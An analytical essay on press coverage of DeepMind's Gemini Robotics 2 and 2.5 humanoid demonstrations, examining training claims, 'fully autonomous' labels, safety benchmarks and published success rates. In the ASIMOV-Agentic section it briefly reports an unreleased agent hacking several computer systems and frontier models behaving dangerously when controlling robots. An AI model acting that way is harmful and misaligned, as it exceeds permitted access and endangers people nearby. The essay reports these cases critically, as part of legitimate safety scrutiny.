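Sixteen months earlier, Ulanoff had covered the first Gemini Robotics for TechRadar under a much more excited headline, *Gemini just got physical and you should prepare for a robot revolution*. At the time, DeepMind was mostly showing robot arms at tables. Ulanoff thought the model could "substantially speed up" the race to build humanoids, and he highlighted a pair of arms that dunked a small ball through a toy basketball hoop, a game the robot had not seen before.

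That headline also overstated the article. Ulanoff ended by warning that most such robots were meant for factories or still in the laboratory, so a Gemini-powered one might take some time to reach anybody's home. He held nearly the same view of home robots in both articles, but his patience with the people selling them changed.

His enthusiasm in 2025 holds up fairly well. He had noted that Google planned to put the model into Apptronik's Apollo, and by July 2026 DeepMind was controlling the whole body of Apollo's successor, which is quick progress for robotics.

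Both articles are less reliable on training. In 2025 Parada claimed that the model could do some tasks "it has never seen before in training", and Meares (2025), in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, describes her team trying out unfamiliar tasks and objects on a two-armed robot. But Parada made that claim about the model's generality, and presented origami separately as an example of dexterity, without claiming that the robot had never practised it. Ulanoff combined the two and wrote that the robots worked from spoken instructions "instead of hours of training on each task". In 2026 he similarly called the bag-tying a breakthrough because the robots "had not been trained on the task", a claim Engadget contradicts. Google DeepMind claims on its product page that Gemini Robotics 2 can do tasks it wasn't trained on, but doesn't give the bag as an example.

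His treatment of rival companies changed the most. In 2025 he cited a Figure demonstration as an earlier sign of the same progress, saying that a humanoid running an OpenAI model had handed a man an apple "without missing a beat". By July 2026 he listed Figure among the companies whose promises did not reflect "the true state of humanoid robots".

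## Engadget and WIRED on autonomy, training and safety

Ulanoff wrote that nobody had trained Apollo 2 to tie a rubbish bag, but Will Knight of WIRED and Lawrence Bonk of Engadget wrote that it had been trained to do so. Knight's article came out on release day and drew on an interview with Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026) reproduced much of it the same day. Bonk's shorter piece takes its Parada quotations from WIRED.

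Bonk calls the video "fairly impressive" but says he is "fairly skeptical of this stuff". He takes reassurance from Google's promise that the video shows "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots, so his approval depends on two claims made by the company selling the technology. He then warns readers about training and safety.

### What the two labels rule out

"Real-time footage" plays at the speed the robot actually moved. Robot makers often speed up their clips because slow robots are dull to watch, and viewers can easily miss a small "10x" in the corner. The real-time label is useful because it lets viewers see how slow the robots are, but it may not apply to every clip in the release. Alicia Kirana Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2: what DeepMind's own numbers show*, a post for the customer-service software company eesel, describes a grid of DeepMind's On-Device 2 clips as showing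 robots "at various speeds".

The label also doesn't rule out cuts. Every shot can run at its true speed even if an editor has removed the time between shots, including anything that went wrong. Utomo quotes a Reddit user who wanted long continuous shots instead of "sizzle reels with 5 second shots", and continuous shots would be a better test.

"Fully autonomous" rules out a person steering the robot's arms and legs during filming. DeepMind's own tests suggest how much a hidden operator could improve a robot's performance. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person controlling the robot remotely and 60.0% when it directed the VLA. A person can correct a clumsy grasp or guess what a vague instruction meant.

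But a robot can be fully autonomous in a room that a film crew has arranged for it. The crew can put the shelves where they stood during training, choose objects familiar from training, reset everything after a failed take and keep somebody by the emergency stop. The wording of an instruction can also make the task easier. The request about the watering can specified the object, the container and the shelf, so the robot didn't have to work out what counted as tidy.

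Letting somebody interfere is an easy way to show that a robot isn't replaying a rehearsed movement. Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025) describes a DeepMind demonstration from that year in which a robot putting fruit into a clear bowl kept adjusting as a person moved the bowl around. Similar footage of Apollo 2, with a stranger moving the green bin halfway through, would have been more informative about the robot than either label.

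### Tesla's party and Google's duck

Bonk contrasts DeepMind's video with a "high-profile demo" of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, that used teleoperators. He doesn't name the event, but he almost certainly means "We, Robot", the party near Los Angeles where Tesla unveiled its Cybercab robotaxi in October 2024. Optimus robots walked among the guests, poured drinks, played games and chatted. Tesla employees controlled much of this remotely, which the company did not explain on stage. Some guests became suspicious because the conversation was too good. When one asked, the voice from a robot behind the bar replied that a human was assisting it.

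The robots were apparently walking under their own control, so the party gave some evidence about Tesla's hardware and balance software, but very little about whether an AI model could pour a drink.

A smaller case from January 2024 is more useful for interpreting DeepMind's labels. Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers spotted what looked like an operator's hand at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. Musk then said that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, but would eventually do so in any environment, without needing a fixed table and a box holding a single shirt. He was acknowledging that the demonstration relied on both an operator and a prepared set-up. Google's "fully autonomous" label rules out an operator but not a prepared set-up.

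Bonk does not mention Google's own history with demo videos. In December 2023, Google launched the first Gemini models with a video in which a person drew a duck, hid a ball under cups and played rock, paper, scissors. A voice appeared to comment live, but Google had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts. The prompt for rock, paper, scissors included a hint that the person was playing a game. The answers did come from Gemini, and a note under the video disclosed that Google had shortened them and cut the delays, but not that it had used still images and typed prompts.

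That is a good reason to examine a Google demonstration closely, but it isn't evidence that the 2026 labels are false. In 2023 Google let viewers assume something untrue. If a person had been steering Apollo 2 in July, "fully autonomous" would have been a false statement to reporters about a robot that Apptronik's engineers also know well. Bonk was probably right to believe the claim. His "stark contrast" with Tesla is accurate about who was moving the robot, though a party with hundreds of guests is also a harder test than an edited video.

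### Had anyone trained the robot to tie the bag?

Knight reports that DeepMind trained the model for the demonstrated tasks with a mix of teleoperation, video examples and simulation. In teleoperation, a person guides the robot through a job while a computer records the camera images and the movement of each joint, and the model learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Video can show many more ways of doing a job, but a video of a person's hands doesn't include the motor commands a robot needs. Simulation lets a virtual robot practise thousands of times without breaking anything, although bin liners are hard to simulate well.

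Bonk lists the same three ingredients in the same order and says that DeepMind specifically trained the model for "every task in the video". He credits WIRED elsewhere, so he probably took this from Knight too, and the two articles should count as one source. "Every" looks like Bonk's addition, because Knight writes of "these tasks" just after describing a robot that tidies shelves.

Still, Knight had interviewed the head of the project, and TechRadar gives no source for the opposite claim. Even a robot that knows what a knot is would also be unlikely to tie one in a bag without practice. The plastic changes shape whenever a finger touches it, and the fingers have to pass one end through a loop while holding the other.

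On its product page, Google DeepMind promises success even on tasks the model wasn't trained to do. This seems to conflict with what Knight says, but both can be true because "untrained" covers very different cases. The easiest is a familiar movement with an unfamiliar object, such as picking up a mug of a new shape. A new combination of familiar movements is harder, and a movement the robot has never made is the hardest.

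DeepMind's best-known example from 2025, the toy basketball dunk, probably belongs to the middle group. Axios reported that the robot had no training for it. But the movement is similar to picking something up and dropping it into a container, which robots practise often. Beyond that, the robot needed only the idea of a dunk, which a model trained on text and images from the web already has.

Google DeepMind's most precise statement is in the On-Device 2 card, where it admits that the smaller VLA is weak on tasks unlike those in its training data. The card also describes the model as competitive with larger ones on familiar ("in-domain") tasks. This implies that the full Gemini Robotics 2 handles unfamiliar tasks better, but the card doesn't specify by how much.

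DeepMind put the model on robots that were new to it and found that it succeeded more often as the hours of data per task increased. On the SO101, a cheap hobbyist arm, success rose from 6.7% with the least data to 53.3% with the most. On the Dexmate, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. The previous On-Device model reached only 6.7% and 33.3% with the same data, so the new one learns far more from each hour, but it still fails most of the time at first. Some of the improvement must come from getting used to a new body rather than a new task. The samples may also have been small. The SO101 percentages would fit as few as 15 attempts each, and with that few, the true success rate behind the 53.3% could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

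Researchers have also found it worthwhile to train models for particular jobs. *CLIFT* repeatedly fine-tunes the first On-Device model to turn it into "humanoid specialists", a term from the paper's title.

So TechRadar's claim about the bag should be dropped. Knight's account stands, and so does Bonk's conclusion that these aren't "general-purpose devices that can do just about anything". The product-page claim should be weakened to say that Gemini Robotics 2 can probably do some tasks nobody trained it for, most likely those close to the ones it was trained on. Parada's team reused the original product-page sentence almost word for word to promote Gemini Robotics 2.5. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) includes learning speed among the newer model's selling points, which would matter little if the model could do new tasks without training.

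Knight wrote that AI models could not yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training, a statement that soon became outdated. By November, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey from a group called Grid Robotics, had cited an early evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, beat specially trained models on many robotics benchmarks with no task-specific tuning. In some set-ups Astra calls ready-made skills, such as a grasping program, and in others it sends movement targets straight to the robot's low-level controller.

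According to the survey, these evaluations differ in how much task knowledge they supply and how many actions they allow, which makes the results hard to compare. Even so, "not yet possible" is too strong for late 2026. The results don't change the verdict on the bag, because they concern a different model and DeepMind had trained its own model for that task.

### "Physical AGI"

Parada told WIRED that the release was "another milestone" towards physical AGI, by which she meant a robot that could do whatever a person can. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a robot that could do a thousand household chores but failed at one other.

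Knight quotes the remark after explaining that the robots needed training for the tasks they performed. He also recalls that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, hopes to build something like Android for robots, an AI system that many manufacturers could install in their own machines. Such a system would have to work on robots and jobs that DeepMind had never seen, so the company has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to stress generality.

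Bonk warns that the robots aren't general-purpose immediately before giving Parada's remark, which makes the ambition look rather doubtful. The Next Web balances the phrase with DeepMind's own figures, which it interprets as showing that the robots are still slow and clumsy at the tasks needing the most dexterity. It also writes that WIRED "framed" the release as a real step toward physical AGI. This is a little unfair to Knight, who used the phrase only when quoting Parada. Slashdot moved the quotation up to its second sentence. It kept the caveat about training but cut a passage in which Knight discussed dangerous behaviour by AI models.

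The company's claims have grown stronger faster than the press's have. In the July announcement, Parada said the team was still working towards human-level dexterity. By November, the team was advertising that Gemini Robotics 2.5 "unlocks human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands and with grippers. Unlike physical AGI, this would be easy to test by giving the robot and a person the same fifty ziplock bags and comparing their failures and times.

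### What ASIMOV-Agentic measures

Bonk worries that AI gets things wrong, and that a mistake by a heavy, human-sized robot is "potentially deadly". Knight's concern is broader. He notes that frontier AI models behaved unexpectedly, and sometimes dangerously, when they controlled robots in earlier research, and that an unreleased OpenAI agent had recently hacked several computer systems. The hacking differs from dropping a kettle because an agent can carry out every step competently and still do something nobody wanted. Parada agreed that the safety question was "even more pressing" for robots, which will face many more situations.

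Both reporters mention DeepMind's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. Developers use it to score a planning model's decisions in a set of test situations, and it does not protect anyone while a robot is working. Bonk describes it as a benchmark "for detecting whether a command will lead to a harmful outcome", which makes it sound like a filter inside the robot. The guardrails that Parada described to WIRED, which DeepMind applies to each model, are separate from the benchmark.

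Hansen and Xu explain that the benchmark tests whether a model can safely direct a VLA. The model, acting as planner, has to enforce safety rules, monitor the surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible and ask a person when something is unclear. For example, if somebody asks a robot to carry a pan of boiling oil past a toddler, the planner should refuse to send that instruction to the VLA. If asked to lift a piano, it should recognise that the robot can't. If asked to "throw out the old medicine" when there are two boxes on the table, it should ask which one. Bonk's summary covers harmful requests but omits impossible and ambiguous ones. Knight does better by mentioning "uncertain" outcomes as well as harmful ones.

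Parada also says the benchmark measures whether the planner can refuse unsafe tool calls "from a VLA". In DeepMind's system, however, the planner calls the VLA, so she presumably meant calls to the VLA.

Neither reporter gives a score for ER 2 on the new benchmark, and nor do DeepMind's two launch posts. Google DeepMind refers readers of the ER 2 model card to a separate safety report for those results. The launch posts did include results from two other safety tests, which Utomo copied out from DeepMind's chart:

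| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 2 is much better than ER 1.6, partly because ER 1.6 was so poor. Two general-purpose models easily beat ER 1.6 on robot safety, even though DeepMind had made it specially for robots. ER 2 leads Claude Opus 5 by only two percentage points on following safety instructions, though that means it makes about half as many errors. ER 2 is well ahead of every other model on human proximity.

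Older results suggest that such tests can be hard. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, summarises an earlier DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. Part of the benchmark tested whether models respected the limits of a particular robot body, such as how far it can reach or how much force it may use. The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all had violation rates of at least 30% when they had to consider the body, the physics and the images together. ER 2's 2.1% failure rate is much lower, but DeepMind reported it under a different test name, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

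*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient". The benchmark measures how an AI model behaves under test conditions. It doesn't certify a complete robot or settle what that robot may do in a particular building. *ARC* proposes its own schemes for filling those gaps, so its verdict is partly promotional, but the distinction is sound. The abilities DeepMind lists for the benchmark all involve making decisions, and none concerns how the robot's body behaves when a joint, battery or connection fails.

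The card for On-Device 2 covers robots' physical behavior more directly. In it, Google DeepMind reports tracking collision rates and movement quality on specific robots but gives no figures for either.

### When somebody walks up to the robot

Hansen and Xu don't say in how many trials ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby. The closest figure is the 93.0% accuracy in the table, which means seven wrong answers in every hundred. It doesn't show how many of those were missed people and how many were false alarms, which are a nuisance but don't hurt anybody.

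Timing could be a bigger problem than accuracy. Utomo reports that the public streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so the distance covered between two images is

1.6 m/s × 1 s = 1.6 m

The proximity test appears to use a limit of one metre. At one image a second, a person could be outside that limit in one image and touching the robot in the next, before the model has begun computing its answer. Developers can allow for this with a much larger stopping distance, and DeepMind may have used a faster set-up in its own trials. But a planner that receives one image a second shouldn't be the only safeguard against a moving robot hitting a child.

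The reference design in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* has a separate monitor for this reason. It tracks the people, the robot and the room at a high rate, and when something urgent happens it can trigger a stop in the low-level controller without waiting for the planner.

Google DeepMind also says that no single safeguard is enough. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the previous generation of models, it compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Layering safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. If a shelf hides a person from the camera, the planner may judge an instruction to be safe and also fail to call a stop, because both decisions rely on the same image. A pressure-sensitive bumper or a floor-level laser scanner would add a safeguard that doesn't depend on that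 image.

The same page says that stopping for people was ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In July Parada correctly called the ability to stop when someone comes too close "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", but a model doesn't meet the standard just by stopping in a demonstration. The ban on safety-critical uses of ER 2 covers any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Read strictly, that would exclude relying on ER 2 alone to stop a heavy humanoid from walking into a person.

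## The success rates behind the demonstration video

DeepMind published eleven success rates with the July videos, and on five of the tasks the robot failed more often than it succeeded. All five were on Apollo 2, the robot shown in the videos tidying shelves and tying a rubbish bag. The videos are still good evidence that Apollo 2 can do these jobs, but not that it would succeed on any given attempt.

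### The eleven figures

DeepMind put the figures in charts. humanoid.guide and Utomo each copied them out, and the two lists agree.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
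| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Kitting (gathering a set of tools) | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

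The first three figures matter most for the tidying video because they cover whole-body control. Apollo 2 did worst with objects on the floor, as one would expect. Bending that far makes balancing harder, and any wobble in the body moves the hand. Reaching a shelf at a convenient height is much easier.

None of the eleven figures is labelled as covering the whole watering-can job. The job starts with picking the can up from a table, so the 68.4% is probably close to an upper limit for completing the job without a second attempt, assuming a watering can is about as hard to grasp as the test objects.

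Longer jobs are harder still. Parada suggests that the model can help a humanoid "clean up a cluttered room". If a room has five things on the floor and each pick-up is independent, the chance of getting all five at the first attempt is 0.457⁵, or about 2%. The robot could retry after each failure, but it would then need about eleven attempts on average to collect all five. The published rates may already allow for some retries within an attempt, in which case the robot's first grasp succeeds less often than those rates.

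Utomo warns that a single blended number would have hidden all of this. The five SharpaWave figures average 48.8%, which describes none of the five tasks well. All eleven average 62%, and the best four average 84%, so DeepMind could have advertised "84% success" without inventing any data. Utomo also looked for similar figures from four other developers, and found a partial set from the startup Physical Intelligence and none from Figure, Tesla or Unitree. Mocking DeepMind's robots for the 36% figure overlooks the fact that most of its rivals haven't published comparable results.

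### Taking a bulb out and putting one in

Apollo 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in, using the same hand and model. Utomo says this is because unscrewing requires less precision, whereas screwing a bulb in requires keeping it aligned while twisting it.

When the robot unscrews a bulb, the bulb is already in the socket and the thread holds it straight. The hand can grip it a little off-centre, turn it, let go and grip again, and the bulb stays where it was. By the time the bulb comes loose, the job is nearly over and the main remaining risk is dropping it.

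The hard part of screwing in a bulb comes at the start. The robot has to bring the base of the bulb to the socket, often with its own fingers blocking the camera's view, and hold it nearly parallel to the socket while it finds the start of the thread. If the bulb tilts, the threads cross and jam. If the robot pushes too gently, the thread doesn't catch, and if it grips too hard, the glass may break. Only the hand supports the bulb during the first turn, so letting go to get a better grip can undo the robot's progress.

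The robot also has to detect when to stop. It is easy to see that a bulb has come out, but a bulb one turn short of tight looks almost the same as a fully tightened one. Utomo reports that ER 2 correctly identified whether a task had succeeded in 87.7% of tests using images and 82.4% using video. Those tests covered tasks in general, and a camera is poorly suited to judging tightness, which a person would feel.

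Someone with a dead bulb needs both halves. If the two steps are independent, the chance of removing one bulb and fitting another is

0.92 × 0.36 ≈ 0.33

That leaves out putting the old bulb down and picking the new one up, so the real figure is probably lower. Google DeepMind's product page nevertheless gives "screwing in a light bulb and tying knots" as its examples of delicate work. Judging by the chart results for the light bulb and the rubbish bag, the robot usually failed at these tasks. The page doesn't mention unscrewing a bulb, which the robot did very well.

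### Hands and grippers

The Franka Duo's lowest success rate with a two-fingered gripper, 74.2%, was higher than four of the five rates for the SharpaWave hand. Utomo concludes that more degrees of freedom produced worse results on fine work, and humanoid.guide describes a "widening gap" between grippers and humanlike hands.

Both conclusions go further than the figures. DeepMind gave the gripper and the hand different tasks, and nobody knows how often a two-fingered gripper could knot a rubbish bag. The Franka Duo also doesn't have to balance on two legs. Showing that the gap is "widening" would take at least two measurements over time, and the July figures provide only one.

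Still, there are good reasons for a gripper to do well on gripper tasks. Two flat fingers closing on a part tend to push it into the middle, which corrects small errors in aim. The model mainly has to control where the gripper goes and when it closes. With the SharpaWave, a finger that arrives early can knock the object away before the others reach it. Training data is also easier to collect for grippers, because a remote operator can just squeeze a trigger. Operating a five-fingered hand requires translating human finger movements into movements of robot fingers with different lengths and joints.

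The hand's tasks also had more stages. Tying a bag means gathering the plastic, making a loop, passing an end through it, changing grip and pulling tight. If there were ten such stages and the robot got each one right 92% of the time, as it does with unscrewing a bulb, it would finish the job 0.92¹⁰, or 43%, of the time, which is almost exactly the reported rate for the bag. The hand could therefore be fairly good at every movement and still fail to tie the bag more than half the time.

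More surprisingly, the gripper did better at precise insertion (89.6%) than at general picking and placing (74.2%), which sounds much easier. The likely explanation is that an insertion test can reuse the same few parts, whereas "general" suggests many different objects, some of them slippery, soft or awkwardly shaped. If so, the model has more trouble with unfamiliar objects than with fine tolerances. That is bad news for a general-purpose robot, which would have to handle many odd objects in a house but would rarely need to insert anything precisely.

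### The figures that reporters picked

News organisations reported different success rates from the same charts. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported the 92% for unscrewing a bulb, and The Chosun Daily, a South Korean newspaper, gave the 44% for tying the bag and the 40% for sealing the ziplock. All three figures are accurate, but a reader would think the hand was nearly finished or that it failed more often than not, depending on which figures they saw.

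The Next Web used all three, which gives a fairer picture, and its description of the robots as slow and clumsy is reasonable for the SharpaWave hand. But its headline is about a humanoid that can walk across a room and tidy up, and the article leaves out the three whole-body figures, which cover tidying. It reports how often the robot can unscrew a bulb, but not that it failed to pick up more than half of the objects on the floor.

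The article also quotes Kanishka Rao, a director of robotics at DeepMind, who described true dexterity as a distant goal and said that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. DeepMind says On-Device 2 needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new robot. That is very few for robotics, but many more than a person needs to learn to handle an unfamiliar object.

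Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, argued about the same numbers. One, whom Utomo quotes, dismissed the demonstrations as "glorified pick and place with low success rates". Another took the 36% as a sign that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, might be right to doubt that VLAs will power future robots. A third replied that language models had gone from 36% to 100% on many benchmarks in eighteen months.

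The reply is the better of the two arguments about the future, because one low score is little evidence of the trend. Its weakness is that a robot improves partly by practising with real objects, which is slower than training on text. A household robot also has to get the same task right every day, whereas a benchmark for language models usually counts a right answer once. A roboticist in the same discussion argued that an algorithm that folds T-shirts 90% of the time is easy, but one that reaches 99% is vastly more complex.

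### How many takes a video needs

As with the rubbish bag, repeated takes can hide a low success rate. Five takes give an 89% chance of at least one good shot of Apollo 2 screwing in a bulb (1 − 0.64⁵). To be 95% sure of a usable shot, a film crew would need two takes of the robot unscrewing a bulb, six of it tying the rubbish bag or sealing the ziplock, seven of it screwing in a bulb and eight of it using the dustpan, yet it would look equally competent in all five clips.

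To film one success at each of the five tasks, the crew would need about twelve attempts in total on average, which might take an hour or two. If the robot had only one attempt at each task in front of an audience, it would complete all five in about one show in 54. This difference is much bigger than most viewers would guess, and an editor can create it just by leaving out the failures.

A company that tests many tasks can publish only the results that suit it, just as it can choose the best takes for a video. DeepMind decided which tasks to put in its charts, though eleven figures are still much better than none. Its selection can't have been very severe, since a company trying to hide its failures would hardly have included the dustpan task.

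### How many attempts DeepMind made

Neither the text of Parada's post nor the reports that transcribed the charts give the number of attempts behind each rate. All five SharpaWave rates are multiples of 4%, which is what 25 attempts at each task would produce. Fifty attempts would also fit, but then each rate would have a 50% chance of being an odd multiple of 2%, such as 38% or 42%, and all five would avoid this only 1 time in 32. So 25 is the best guess, but DeepMind has not confirmed it.

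With 25 attempts, luck has a large effect. The last column below gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval for each task, which is roughly the range of true success rates consistent with the result.

| SharpaWave task | Successes, if 25 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a bulb | 23 | 75% to 98% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 11 | 27% to 63% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | 10 | 23% to 59% |
| Screw in a bulb | 9 | 20% to 55% |
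| Use a dustpan | 8 | 17% to 52% |

The robot is better at unscrewing than at the other four tasks. The order of those four means almost nothing, since only three successes separate the best from the worst. A journalist would have little basis for writing that the robot ties bags better than it uses a dustpan.

The uncertainty in these rates carries over into every calculation based on them. With five takes, the chance of getting a usable shot of the robot screwing in a bulb is 67% if the true success rate is 20%, and 98% if it is 55%.

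The other rates don't match any whole number of successes in 25 attempts. If each rate is successes divided by attempts, the 76.3% for shelves needs at least 38 attempts and the 45.7% for the floor at least 35. Even with those minimum numbers, the gap between shelf and floor is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between shelf and table easily could be. DeepMind may have averaged the rates over several objects or tasks, though, in which case we can't infer the number of attempts from them.

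Confidence intervals also don't account for how the success rate might change under different conditions. If all 25 attempts used the same brand of bag in the same room, they measure only how well the robot handles that bag in that room. A thinner bag or a darker kitchen could produce a very different rate.

### What a sound test needs

A success rate is one part of a good evaluation. In *where autonomy works evaluating robot capabilities in 2026*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, judges robots on reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and whether the skills transfer to other work. Reliability includes both how often a robot fails and the ways it fails.

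By that standard, DeepMind answered about half of the first question. Its charts show how often the robots failed but not how they failed, which can matter more. A robot that leaves a ziplock bag half open wastes a minute, but one that crushes a light bulb leaves glass on the floor, and one that falls over while reaching for a toy causes the kind of problem Qualcomm had in Taipei. DeepMind conceded that its robots were slow but didn't say how long each task took.

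Epoch AI also scores each task by whichever robot does it best, whatever its shape. That is a sensible way to find out which jobs machines can do, but it gives humanoids no credit for tasks that another kind of robot does better. If a pair of fixed arms packs tools more reliably than Apollo 2, the score for that task is based on the arms.

Researchers have developed better ways to compare models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran blind, randomised trials. The people running the robot didn't know which model was controlling it, so they couldn't unconsciously favour the newer one when placing the objects. In the RoboArena project (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and compared two models at a time without knowing which was which. Developers can't easily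 tune a model for these tasks because they don't know them in advance.

A good test should also specify before the first attempt how long the robot has, whether it may try again after dropping something, and what counts as done. Testers could score a bag with a loose knot as either a success or a failure. With 25 attempts, rescoring three failures as successes raises the success rate by twelve percentage points.

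Measuring a success rate near 44% to within five percentage points either way takes about 380 attempts. At five minutes each, including resetting the scene, that is 32 hours for one task. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a single failure. It isn't surprising that laboratories stop at 25 attempts, which is enough to distinguish a robot that usually succeeds from one that usually fails.

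Simulation is cheaper, but DeepMind's own results show why it can't simply replace real tests. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 60.0% when it directed a real VLA and 42.9% when it directed a simulated one. Its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 48.6% and 37.4%. The newer planner scored higher in both tests, but its lead was about half as large in the simulated one. Such a simulator is useful for choosing between two models, but much less useful for predicting how often a robot will succeed in somebody's kitchen.

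Shared benchmarks would help too, if they were hard enough. A Hacker News commenter who works on such models said that nearly everything now scores about 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and that most companies and researchers have their own tests. DeepMind's July charts, which are an example of such tests, are informative about its own robots but can't be used to rank them against anyone else's.

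### Gemini Robotics 2.5

DeepMind followed the July model with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the task type, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

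The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 published before-and-after figures for seven of the tasks in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
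| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These improvements are too large for luck to explain, even if DeepMind made only about 20 attempts at each task, but they are not typical. 智东西 describes the 30% to 100% as a relative gain, so a category at the top of that range doubled its success rate, for example from 40% to 80%. Every task in the table more than doubled its rate, with the hanging cup improving by a factor of 2.6 and the tongs by a factor of 20. The seven tasks therefore look like highlights from the 200, and a reader who treats them as representative will overestimate how much the model improved.

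The 100% success rate for the tongs may also overstate the model's reliability. The baseline of 5% requires at least 19 attempts, since one success in 18 would round to 6%. If DeepMind gave both models 20 attempts, a perfect score would still fit a true success rate as low as 84%.

The dustpan results show why these figures can't be combined with the July ones to show a trend. In July, Gemini Robotics 2 managed its dustpan task in 32% of attempts. In November, the baseline for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan was 0%. If the baseline were the July model doing the same task, it should have succeeded about eight times in 25 attempts, and the chance of its failing all 25 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The two tests must have differed in some other way. The November task may have been harder, the robot or its hand may have been different, or the baseline may not have been the July model as DeepMind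 released it. 智东西 describes it only as the earlier baseline model.

The rise from 0% to 52% is therefore a fair comparison within the November test, but the apparent rise from 32% to 52% doesn't measure improvement. The list has no new figures for the rubbish bag, the ziplock or the light bulb, the most widely discussed weaknesses of the July model. Repeating those tasks under the July conditions would have been the simplest way to show progress.

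The model fails to fold a pair of trousers six times out of ten, so it doesn't handle laundry with the "human-level dexterity" that Parada's team advertises, though it may reach that level with pastries.

Some of the improvement came from Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that DeepMind used to train the robots. 智东西 explains that Argon builds a realistic virtual copy of a scene and generates thousands of variations for practice, which DeepMind combines with demonstrations on real robots. Argon also analyzes videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real machines. This partly addresses Rao's complaint about learning efficiency, because although the robot still doesn't learn from one or two mistakes, it can make many more of them in a simulator, where they do little harm.

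### The 96% in the car factory

The most quoted figure from November was Apollo 2's 96% success rate on working production lines, where DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz deployed it at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Without a person controlling it, the robot took metal brackets from a bin of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order they were needed on the line, a job 凤凰网 describes as kitting.

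This is the best evidence so far that a DeepMind model can make a humanoid useful. Conditions are harder in a factory than on a film set, but Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. He also said that this followed a few weeks of post-training, which is extra training of an existing model for a specific job, in this case working with brackets.

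It also wasn't doing what was new in the July release. An ER model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Neither Chinese report describes the VLA as controlling the legs. The 96% should therefore be compared with the gripper's 78.9% for kitting tools, which is also a result for sorting parts, rather than read as an improvement on the 45.7% for picking things up off the floor.

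凤凰网 points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the time each one took or the pace of the line. If the robot made 25 attempts, 96% means 24 successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it made 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%. The same 96% could therefore mean very different results for a factory manager.

The reports also don't specify whether an attempt was one bracket or a full container. If it was one bracket and a container holds ten, the robot would fill about two containers in three without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). One reader quoted by 智东西 wrote that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. That is right if an error stops the line or puts the wrong bracket in a car, but the 4% is only a nuisance if the robot notices that it has dropped a part and picks up another. A list of failure types would therefore be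 more useful here than a more precise success rate.

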